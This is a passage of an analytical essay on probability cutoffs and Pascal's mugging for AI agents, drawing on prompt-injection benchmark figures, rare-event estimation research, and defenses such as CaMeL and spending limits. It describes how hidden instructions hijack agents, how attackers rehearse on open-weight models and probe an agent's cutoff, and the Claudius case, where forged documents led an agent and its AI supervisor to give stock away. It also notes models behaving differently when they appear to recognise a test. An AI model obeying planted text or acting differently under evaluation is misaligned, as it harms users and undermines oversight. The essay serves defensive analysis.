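The pump that Kosonen considers most serious attacks the principle of independence. This principle holds that if an agent prefers X to Y, it should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same in both cases. A cutoff can reverse the preference, because reducing both chances may push one below θ and leave the other above it. With figures added for θ = 10^-12, the pump works as follows:

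1. The agent has a ticket that pays 10^15 units if a certain event happens. The event has a probability of 1.5 × 10^-12, so the ticket counts and is worth 1,500 units.
2. Before anyone knows whether the event will happen, an exploiter offers to fix the ticket's terms for a fee of 10 units. If the agent refuses and the event happens, he will make a second offer, a fair coin toss for 10^16 units in place of the 10^15.
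3. The agent knows that it would accept the coin toss, which would then be worth 5 × 10^15 units. Refusing the fee therefore amounts to accepting a 0.75 × 10^-12 chance of 10^16 units. This is below θ, so the agent values it at nothing.
4. The agent pays the 10 units, although it could have kept its original ticket for free by refusing both offers.

An agent without a cutoff would value the chance at the coin toss at 7,500 units. It would refuse to pay the fee to keep the worse ticket, and it would take the toss if it came.

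Adding up the probabilities over the agent's whole life doesn't help, because the agent has already considered the whole sequence. The trouble arises because the probabilities change partway through. Before the event, the two outcomes of the coin toss have a total probability below θ, but after it, each has a probability of one half. A plan that looks best at the start therefore stops looking best once the event happens.

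The agent could commit at the start to refusing both offers, which philosophers call resolute choice. Software does something similar when it sets in advance how many messages a key can be used for and stops using the key at that limit. Resolute choice defeats this pump, but Kosonen shows that it can lead to much worse decisions when losses are possible.

Suppose, as in Kosonen's cases, that an event has a probability of 2 × 10^-12. If it happens, the agent can take nothing or accept a gamble with a 49% chance of a catastrophe and a 51% chance of a trivial gain. At the start, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.98 × 10^-12, which is below the agent's cutoff, so the agent ignores it. The gain has a probability of 1.02 × 10^-12, which is above the cutoff, so the agent counts it and plans to gamble. If the event then happens and the agent keeps to its plan, it accepts a 49% chance of catastrophe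 for a trivial gain, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Kosonen adds that even an agent that doesn't believe in sticking to plans would commit to this choice at the start if it could.

Ignoring later choices doesn't work either. Kosonen imagines a cutoff just below 1% and an agent that judges each offer on its own. The agent risks a cent for a 1% chance of $10. If it wins, it risks $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it risks $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. The chance of winning each bet is above the cutoff, but the chance of winning all three is one in a million.

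A defender could say that the agent in the pump never had the option of keeping its ticket for free, since it knew that it would accept the coin toss. Kosonen replies that this explains why the agent pays but doesn't justify it, because the argument is about whether an agent should have such preferences. She concludes in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), the published version, that the pump undermines the plausibility of discounting small probabilities. This seems right about a cutoff as a general theory of rational choice. The pump also doesn't need an event with a probability close to θ. With suitable prizes, an event with a probability of 10^-7 followed by a one in a million gamble would work just as well, because the combined chance of 10^-13 is below θ. But the pump adds little to what a dishonest stranger can already take from an agent with a cutoff. If the agent believes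 his second offer enough for the pump to work, he could sell it that gamble alone for far more than the pump's fee.

Cryptographers avoid the problem because their games end when the attacker wins. The designer limits the chance of a win beforehand, and there are no choices left to make after one. But an agent has to keep choosing after something unlikely happens, and an outcome it had ignored may then have a 49% chance.

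Agents without a cutoff also have trouble with series of choices. Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utility are open to money pumps too, and that paying a Pascal's mugger is itself very close to being exploited. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such an agent values the St. Petersburg game above any finite prize, so it would give up whatever it won in one game to play another.

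## Do today's AI agents have anything like a security parameter?

The agents in these arguments calculate with explicit credences and utilities. The AI agents people used in 2026 are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, which can read files, browse the web and run software on a user's behalf. An attacker can manipulate them without promising anything. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if its user had given it.

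Prompt injection and Pascal's mugging exploit different weaknesses. An agent that falls for an injection mistakes a stranger's words for its user's, whereas one that falls for a mugging knows the offer comes from a stranger, understands it, and accepts because the expected value is high. A cutoff on credences would not stop injections, and an agent immune to injections could still pay a mugger. But in both cases the attacker only has to write some text and can easily try again. Testers have measured prompt injection many times, and their results are the best available evidence of how hard it is to manipulate a real agent with words.

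### How often hostile text works

Some of the most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests. They come from a test in which the security firm Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to its public competitions and that had worked against many models. The test's 37 scenarios involved writing code, using software tools, and operating a computer through its screen. The attacks were meant to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

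A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. The table adds results for older Claude models. The rows come from different tests, so only the first three are directly comparable.

| Model | Test | One try | More tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, updated version | 0.1% | 0.7% in 10, 1.0% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | same | 0.4% | 3.6% in 10, 4.8% in 15 |
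| Claude Fable 5 | same | 0.6% | 4.9% in 10, 6.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is rounded. The card reports five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, which is 0.07%, or about 2^-10.5. A probability of 2^-40 is almost 800 million times smaller. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, so the rate in Anthropic's own products may be lower. But Gray Swan used a fixed collection of attacks, whereas a determined attacker would adapt the attacks to the model.

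Other models did worse on the same benchmark. Attacks on the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and for most of the others the rate was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker with newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate within 15 tries, at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

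Public competitions have measured how often live human attackers succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a 2025 competition that The Decoder reported on, attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. Attackers succeeded at least once against every system in both competitions.

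### What more tries buy the attacker

For Fable 5.1, the attacker's chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. At 0.07% per attempt, the union bound limits the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts to 1.05%, and the measured rate is 1.0%.

With weaker models, the attacker's success rate grows more slowly as tries accumulate. If every try against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, ten tries would succeed 38% of the time and 100 tries 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others resist nearly everything, so a run of failures suggests that the attacker is facing a hard one. Against Opus 4.6, for example, an attacker with 200 tries usually succeeded when the agent operated a computer through its screen, but never in a constrained coding environment.

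An attacker who finds a text that works on one AI agent can reuse it on others running the same model, because all copies of the model are identical. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it. Users' different tools and settings may sometimes stop the attack from working. In encryption, by contrast, each person draws their own random key, so finding one person's key reveals nothing about anyone else's.

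The attacker may not need to practise on his victims. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Nemotron and test attacks on their own machines, which turns an online attack into an offline one because no defender can count or stop the attempts. With a closed model, he has to buy access and risk losing his account, but he can still rehearse before attacking a victim.

The measured rates also depend on who is attacking. In July 2026, the Opus 5 system card gave a 2.0% success rate within 15 tries, according to an excerpt in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The later Fable 5.1 card gave 4.8% for Opus 5. The rate probably rose mainly because the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Testers had also started running the model with classifiers that pass some risky requests to an older model, but the card reported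 no sign that this made attacks easier.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows an even larger gap. OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, a set of 15 tries would succeed at most 0.75% of the time. On Gray Swan's benchmark in July, 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time. The two tests use different kinds of injection, so the figures don't conflict. But OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red's attacks, and an outside attacker is unlikely to use only those.

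A benchmark tests an agent only against the attacks in its collection. Even a perfect score would therefore support a weaker kind of claim than 128 bits of security, which covers every attacker who stays within a stated running time.

### Why testing cannot establish 2^-40

Suppose an agent passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 - p)^n, which is close to e^(-pn) when p is small. Setting that equal to 5% gives

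pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

A tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is often called the rule of three.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. If we count each scenario as one independent test, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/129, or 2.3%. This good result is therefore still consistent with one success in every 43 attempts.

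To bring the bound down to 2^-40, a tester would need about 3.3 × 10^12 tests (3 × 2^40) without a successful attack. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $3.3 billion. A bound of 2^-128 would take about 10^39 tests, and a laboratory running a trillion per second would need around 3 × 10^19 years. Each successful attack also raises the bound. With five successful attacks in 7,124 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on Fable 5.1's rate is about 0.15%, twice the measured rate.

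The rule also assumes that the tests resemble what the agent will face, but an attacker has good reason to choose inputs unlike those in the tests. OpenSSL's primality test had the same problem with numbers chosen to fool it.

The agent may also behave differently when it appears to recognize a test. Anthropic found that the possibility of a test came up more often in the outputs of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, than in those of its other recent models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

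Cryptographers derive their probabilities by counting equally likely keys rather than by testing, and they use reductions to extend an assumption about one well-studied problem to a larger system. Nobody has found anything in a language model to count in the same way.

### Estimating what nobody can sample

Some researchers are trying to estimate a model's rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the problem as estimating the probability that a random input produces some behaviour, given a model, a source of random inputs, and a precise test for the behaviour. With n samples, one can easily measure probabilities above about 1/n. If the probability is far below 1/n, the sample will almost always contain no cases, so it can't distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20.

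They studied a very simple behaviour, in which the model's next output is one particular token (a word or piece of a word). This is much easier to define than "the agent sends money to a stranger", which may take many steps and depend on what the user wanted.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, covers the same kind of behaviour at probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. Its method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. A score measures how close an input comes to producing the target token, and the method estimates the chance of reaching each level of the score from the level before. If there are nine levels, and a tenth of the inputs reach the first and a tenth of those at each level reach the next, the rare event has a probability of (1/10)^9, or 10^-9, but the method only has to estimate probabilities of 1 in 10.

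The errors multiply too. If each of the nine estimates were 20% too high, the result would be about five times too high. An estimate that far off would still be useful, since it could distinguish 10^-9 from 10^-6, but the error could be much larger if the method never reached one of the important levels.

Such estimates are hard to judge by squared error. If the true probability is 10^-9 and the estimate is 10^-5, the squared error is only about 10^-10, although the estimate is 10,000 times too high. The 2026 paper therefore introduces a family of scoring rules for comparing estimates across many orders of magnitude. The rules are meant to reflect the consequences of errors in either direction, since underestimating can hide a real failure and overestimating can waste an auditor's time.

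Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how risk grows as more people use a model. They measure how likely each query in a test set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. Most queries may be nearly harmless, but a widely used model will receive many more than the testers tried, and the worst of them will probably be more likely to produce the behaviour than any query in the test set. Jones and colleagues estimate how much more likely with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from shorter records.

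These forecasts work only if future queries resemble the ones in the test set. Jones and colleagues hope this is true for many kinds of risk, and suggest building the test set from past usage or small trials. They also propose adding uncertainty estimates and checking how well the extreme-value distribution fits. Assuming that future queries will resemble the test set seems reasonable for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker looks for queries that ordinary users would never send.

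One could instead search directly for inputs that trigger the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find inputs too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss dangerous ones because it covered the wrong part of the input space. Finding very rare inputs is less of a problem when someone may send one on purpose.

Even if these methods worked perfectly for probabilities down to 10^-9, that limit would still be about 1,000 times larger than 2^-40. They also estimate an average probability over some source of inputs, but the risk to an agent that reads strangers' emails depends on the probability that the best text an attacker can find will succeed.

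### Is there anything to turn up?

An AI developer can adjust several things, but nobody has shown that any of them works like key length, where an increase adds little work for the defender and a great deal for the attacker.

Training against attacks is the most obvious candidate. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as some of its largest post-training jobs, which refine a model after its initial training. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, and OpenAI found no loss of ability. That is a substantial improvement of about 2.6 bits. But reducing Fable 5.1's rate of 2^-10.5 to 2^-40 would take more than 11 sixfold improvements in a row. Nobody can calculate beforehand how much computing the next one will take, or whether it will hold against attacks not used in training.

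Making a model more capable does not reliably make it more resistant to injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable.

Adding more layers of defence looks more promising. Some of Anthropic's products check incoming text for injections before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier can block dangerous actions. If each layer missed one attack in 100 and the misses were independent, six layers together would miss one in 10^12, or about 2^-40. The number of layers would then be a security parameter, since each new layer would make an attack 100 times less likely to succeed while adding a roughly fixed amount of computation.

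The difficulty is that the layers may not fail independently. If each layer is a trained model, text that fools one may well fool another, and an attacker can look for text that fools them all. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards reduced attackers' success rate within 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%. Such high rates may hide part of the benefit, but the reduction is far smaller than the hundredfold one that independent layers would need.

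A defender can also limit the number of tries, as a bank does with PINs. This takes few resources, but halving the number of tries at best halves the attacker's chance of success, and the limit is hard to enforce when anyone can send an email or publish a web page.

### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

A different approach is to let hostile text fool a model but prevent the model from doing much harm as a result. The best-known design is CaMeL, from a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and others called "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

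1. One language model sees the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan for carrying it out.
2. A second language model reads untrusted material such as emails and web pages. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

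Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to a colleague, and an attacker has planted text that replaces the colleague's address with the attacker's. The second model may accept the planted text and return the attacker's address. The interpreter still has a record that the address came from an untrusted source, and if the policy forbids sending private files to such addresses, the interpreter blocks the transfer. Better wording doesn't help the attacker because the interpreter's check doesn't depend on how convincing the text is.

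*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark, with comparable performance on the agent's tasks. Microsoft has developed FIDES, a design that also tracks the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

This protection is closer to cryptography than training is, because it follows from the structure of the system. Like a cryptographic proof, it also depends on assumptions, in this case that the interpreter works correctly and the policy forbids the right things. People can at least inspect a policy and a conventional program line by line, which nobody can yet do with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

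The protection makes agents less useful. The first model has to write its plan before it receives any of the data, so it needs a description of the form the data will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that send each other messages, found that the agents became reasonably useful only after the researchers added a full description of every tool's output. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. A request such as "Do whatever my landlord's email asks" is harder to handle, because the agent has to take instructions from text that the design treats as untrusted.

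These designs also lack a security parameter. A policy either allows untrusted text to influence an action or forbids it, and each new prohibition removes something the agent could have done for its user. Lengthening a cryptographic key doesn't limit which messages the user can send.

A design like CaMeL also wouldn't settle what to do about a Pascal's mugging. If the user has authorized the agent to consider offers from strangers and spend money on the good ones, paying a mugger may not break any rule. The policy could cap how much the agent may spend, but the agent would still need a way to judge the mugger's promise.

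### Has anyone tried to mug a language model?

No published experiment seems to have tested language models on Pascal's mugging, so we can't infer from the rates above how often today's agents would pay.

The closest experiments use simpler gambles. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested models on the St. Petersburg game and concluded that they can make choices that look human without deciding the way people do. People's reasoning tends to shift predictably when the structure of the game changes, but a model's sensible-looking answer in the standard game is little guide to what it will do in an altered one. Likewise, a model may refuse Bostrom's mugger because its training data included discussions of the puzzle, then accept a similar offer presented as a business proposal.

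*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that language models' choices support prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risks. The theory holds that people tend to overweight small probabilities and that their choices depend on how the options are described. The size of this framing effect in the models varied across scenarios. If the effect also appears with very small probabilities, a model's stated credence in a promise may be a poor guide to whether the model will pay.

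An experimenter could test for a cutoff directly by asking the model how likely a stranger is to keep his promise, then raising the promised reward from a thousand units to 10^30 while keeping the price at 5. If its credence doesn't fall as the promise grows, an agent that maximizes unbounded expected utility should start paying once the reward exceeds 5 divided by that credence, while an agent with a cutoff above that credence should never pay. A thousand refusals in a row would be encouraging, but by the 3/n rule they would show only that the model pays less than about 0.3% of the time on such offers.

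## How would a cutoff for an AI agent be set from attacker cost?

The closest published proposal bases the cutoff on the agent's own reliability, not on what an attacker must spend. In *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), Razdan proposes that an AI agent should ignore any hypothesis less likely than a failure of its own reasoning, whether from a hardware fault, corrupted software, false perception or deception. If the agent estimates the chance of such a failure at 10^-10, Razdan's example for a well-designed system, the cutoff θ must be at least 10^-10. The paper is a short, single-author preprint dated 7 January 2026, and IEEE, an association of engineers, has since published a version.

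A designer could estimate the breakdown rate from component failures and records of past errors, without considering what anyone promises. This provides a basis for setting the cutoff θ, which most defences of cutoffs lack.

### A cutoff based on reliability

Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less likely than a breakdown, then a breakdown will better explain any evidence for it, so no evidence can raise the hypothesis above the cutoff. The idea comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, he discusses a woman who reportedly guessed 9,410 out of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give about 7,420. Jaynes gave telepathy a starting probability of 10^-10. He thought trickery or error more likely than that, and either could produce such a score just as easily, so more spectacular reports made him suspect deception more strongly.

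Jaynes drew a weaker conclusion than Razdan, though. He thought advocates of telepathy could persuade scientists if they first ruled out deception. He also recalled that educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore until French scientists studied the stones that fell at Laigle in 1803.

A cryptographic key is a clearer counterexample. Before an agent opens a file containing a random 128-bit key, its credence in any particular key is 2^-128, far below 10^-10. After reading the file, it can be nearly certain of the key. A faulty agent might misread the file, but it is extremely unlikely to misread it as that exact string. A breakdown is the better explanation only when it predicts the evidence about as well as the hypothesis does.

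Counting deception as a breakdown can also set θ high enough that the agent ignores serious risks. In the Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.07% of the time. An agent with that failure rate would need a θ of at least 7 × 10^-4, so it would ignore every risk smaller than about 1 in 1,400, including the risk of a fatal engine failure on an airliner. Leaving deception out might lower θ to 10^-10, but θ would then measure things like hardware faults, which have little to do with how easily a stranger can tell a convincing story. Either way, an unreliable agent gets a higher cutoff than a reliable one, and so more protection from muggers.

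Razdan also suggests adjusting θ where deception attempts are frequent. If frequent attempts raised θ, an attacker could send thousands of obvious scams until θ exceeded the probability of a real danger, which the agent would then overlook.

The rule can even be impossible to satisfy. Razdan follows Nicholas Smith in requiring that θ be no larger than the probability of the most likely outcome. In a lottery with 10^13 equally likely prizes, θ would have to be at most 10^-13 to meet this requirement, but at least 10^-10 to account for possible breakdowns.

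### Copies of an agent fail together

Razdan claims that a committee can safely use a lower cutoff, because the chance that most of its members fail at once falls exponentially with their number. For three independent agents that each fail with probability 10^-10, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10^-20. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, they fail together with probability 10^-12, about 33 million times larger.

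The cheapest committee consists of copies of one language model, and their errors are far from independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models infer what their teammates in a task wanted or believed. The error rate fell from 32% for the weakest model to 11% for the strongest, but the chance that three copies of the same model all misread a teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

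Taking more samples from one model helps just as little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Averaging N answers with correlation ρ is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N - 1)ρ)

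independent ones. For 30 answers, that comes to 1.1.

A committee of different models does better, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Openly available models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6. According to Li and Hai's formula, a majority vote at that correlation among models that are each right 80% of the time would be wrong about 14% of the time, however many models voted. With independent errors, the rate would fall towards zero as more models voted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on software testing, likewise reports that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent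 errors.

It is also unclear how to pick models that fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. But Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after allowing for ability and type of task. A designer would therefore have to measure the correlation between the models they are considering.

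All these studies measured common mistakes, not failures as rare as 10^-10, so we can't use them to estimate how often a whole committee would fail. They do suggest that multiplying the members' failure rates together is a mistake. It is even harder to justify against a mugger, who can look for a story that fools every copy.

### A design that starts from the attacker

A designer could instead follow the cryptographer's procedure. In an invented example, a firm runs 1,000 copies of a buying agent. Each copy reads 100 offers from strangers every day and may pay for the ones it judges worthwhile. The firm values each additional dollar equally, without limit, so one unit of utility is one dollar.

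The designer first defines the bad event as the agent's copies together losing more than $10,000 in one year to strangers who break their promises. The limit applies to their combined losses, so an attacker can't avoid it by taking a little from each copy.

Next, the designer lists attackers by how much they can spend, as Blaze and colleagues do in their analysis. The list includes a prankster with $10, a fraud ring with $10,000 and a large organization with $10 million.

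The copies read 36.5 million offers a year, so attackers get many tries. Resending the same offer can also work, since a language model may answer the same text differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* criticizes current safety tests for ignoring this randomness.

The number of tries matters because θ is the lowest credence the agent will act on, not the attacker's chance of success. If θ is 10^-9, a mugger gets paid whenever the agent gives his story a credence of at least 10^-9 and the promised reward is large enough. The firm therefore has to limit how often the agent gives a worthless story that much credence. To expect no more than one such mistake a year, it would need a rate below 1 in 36.5 million tries. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 110 million realistic tests without a mistake.

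The designer then asks what an attacker must buy. A stranger promises 10^12 dollars, and the agent's credence in the promise is 10^-15. The designer guesses that even $10 million worth of evidence could make the promise at most 100,000 times more credible, bringing it to 10^-10. Allowing another factor of ten for safety gives θ = 10^-9. To reach the cutoff, an attacker needs evidence that multiplies the odds by a million. (The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For credences this small, they are practically the same as the credence.)

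This looks like a cryptographer's margin, but it depends on the guess about what $10 million can buy, and the market for forged evidence works very differently from a search for a key.

### What forged evidence costs

Suppose an attacker can buy a forged bank statement and a forged laboratory report for $100 each. If the agent multiplies the odds by 1,000 for each one, its credence rises from 10^-15 to 10^-12 and then to 10^-9. The attacker has spent $200 to reach the cutoff, so a design meant to resist someone with $10 million fails against the fraud ring.

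The costs of the forgeries add up while their effects multiply. If each forgery costs k dollars and multiplies the odds by r, raising a credence from p to θ costs about

k × log(θ/p) / log r

The attacker's cost therefore grows only with the logarithm of the protection, whereas the cost of searching for a key grows in proportion to the number of keys. The table compares the two, starting from a point where $100 is enough for either attack.

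| Factor the attacker must overcome | Cost with $100 forgeries | Cost if it grew like a key search |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | $100 | $100 |
| 10^6 | $200 | $100,000 |
| 10^9 | $300 | $100 million |
| 10^12 | $400 | $100 billion |

Raising the cutoff θ by a factor of 1,000 makes the attacker supply only one more document, but it also makes the agent ignore real risks up to 1,000 times more likely than those it ignored before. A cutoff therefore lacks the advantage that makes large margins practical in cryptography, where a little more work for the defender means far more work for the attacker.

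Witnesses may cost an attacker less than documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an argument about miracles that the computing pioneer Charles Babbage made in 1837. He argued that enough independent witnesses can outweigh the improbability of any miracle if they tell the truth more often than not. If each witness doubles the odds, 20 witnesses multiply them by 2^20, or just over a million.

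An attacker can buy 20 online accounts and have them all vouch for him. Most platforms check that a new account has a real phone number by texting it a code, but some businesses sell ways around this check. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost $0.26 on average in the United States during the year to July 2025, $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan. Verifying 20 American accounts would therefore cost $5.20, which even the prankster can afford. With one large provider, only 21% of the researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded. If the attacker had to pay for failures at that rate too, he would still spend only about $25.

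### Attacker cost belongs in the likelihoods

There is a good reply to this attack. An agent that lets $200 worth of paper multiply its odds by a million has misjudged the evidence, and the proper repair is to judge it better. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, gives

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | honest) / P(evidence | lying)

The last term in the formula is the chance that a liar would produce the same evidence. It depends on what forging the evidence would cost and what the liar hopes to gain.

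Suppose that only one liar in 1,000 would pay $100 for a forged bank statement. If an honest stranger would certainly have a real one, the statement multiplies the odds by 1,000. But perhaps half of the liars who paid for that forgery would also pay for a forged laboratory report, so the report multiplies the odds by only 2. The two documents raise the credence from 10^-15 to 2 × 10^-12, which is still only 1/500 of θ.

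If the agent might pay $1,000, forging both documents is a good investment, and perhaps half of all liars would do it. The two documents together would multiply the odds by only 2. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the agent might pay, so the agent can't assign a fixed multiplier to each type of document.

Babbage's argument fails against bought accounts for the same reason. Once one account has vouched for the stranger, 19 more from the same seller add almost no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the assumption of independent witnesses "should not be made casually." It also quotes the philosopher David Hume's maxim that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous. Testimony from bought accounts does not meet that standard, because an attacker can back a false claim with 20 of them for $5.20, at 26 cents each.

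Real agents have fallen for evidence of this kind. In late 2025, Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs let an AI agent, Claudius, run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. In Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, a reporter showed Claudius a fake PDF about the business's legal status and fake board minutes. The minutes suspended all for-profit vending and the authority of a second AI agent meant to supervise Claudius. Claudius told the supervisor, which accepted the news after some discussion, and everything in the machine became free.

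The case shows how little it takes to forge two documents, and that a supervisor adds little protection if it relies on the agent it supervises for its evidence. It was not a Pascal's mugging, because no enormous promise was involved. Journalists had been trying for weeks to talk Claudius into giving away goods, and one had already got every price cut to zero by inventing a company rule. A liar in that newsroom was very likely to produce documents like these, so both agents should have given them almost no weight. Anthropic noted that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it gives to customers.

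Digital signatures would have helped in the newsroom. The sender of a message computes a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, forging a signature in a sound scheme is about as hard as guessing a 128-bit key. If the agents had accepted only board decisions that the board had signed, the reporter would have had to steal a key or persuade a board member to sign.

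Signatures do much less against a mugger, because they are strong evidence of who sent a message but not that its promise is true. Anyone can make a pair of keys and sign a lie. If liars sign their promises as readily as honest people do, a signature doesn't change the odds that the promise is true. It helps only if the agent already knows something about the key's owner, such as that they have kept past promises or have assets a court could seize.

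An act is stronger evidence if it is easy for an honest person and expensive for a liar. The agent could ask the stranger for a deposit larger than the payment he wants, and keep it if he breaks his promise. Someone who can deliver 10^12 dollars should be able to find $1,000. The deposit would protect the firm whatever the agent's credence, but it would also exclude an honest inventor with no savings.

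The agent could also choose the test itself. Jaynes mentions that when he and a colleague claimed a huge improvement in a method of analysing data, other scientists at first thought them charlatans. The method was accepted after the two gave away their program so that doubters could run it on data they chose themselves. Using fresh random bases in primality testing likewise lets the tester choose the test.

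### When the attacker knows the cutoff

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle when they design a system, assuming that the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. They do this because methods leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a method.

The cutoff θ is part of the agent's method. Every copy uses the same value, and an attacker with access to a copy can find it. Suppose he knows only that θ lies between 10^-15 and 10^-3, a range of about 40 doublings. He can prepare stories and use his own copy to measure how much credence the agent gives each one. He can then promise an enormous reward with each story and see which offers the agent accepts. By halving the range each time, he can find θ to within a factor of two in six offers. A designer would gain little by picking a secret θ at random for each copy, since 40 distinguishable values provide only about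 five bits of secrecy.

The attacker will therefore build a story that reaches θ and no further, because evidence costs him money and a bigger promise doesn't. At a credence of 10^-9, a promise of 10^12 dollars has an expected value of

10^-9 × 10^12 = 1,000 dollars

The agent will pay up to $1,000 for the attacker's promise, and more if he promises more. Once his story is good enough to pass the cutoff, the cutoff doesn't limit how much he can take.

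### Limiting the loss

A spending limit covers this gap because it doesn't depend on the agent's credences. If the firm lets each copy pay at most $50 for an unproven offer, a copy can lose only $50 to the promise of 10^12 dollars or to a promise of 10^30 dollars.

A limit on each decision is not enough by itself. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, so thirteen purchases at that limit would exceed its starting balance. By Stern's account, it was more than $1,000 in debt even before the forged documents appeared, partly because it had given stock away. A limit has to cover everything an attacker might want, including goods, data and prices.

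The firm should therefore also limit the total. If all 1,000 copies share a limit of $10,000 a year, at $50 per payment, they can make 200 unproven payments before a person has to approve the next one. The copies then cannot lose more than $10,000 a year to strangers, which directly meets the design's target.

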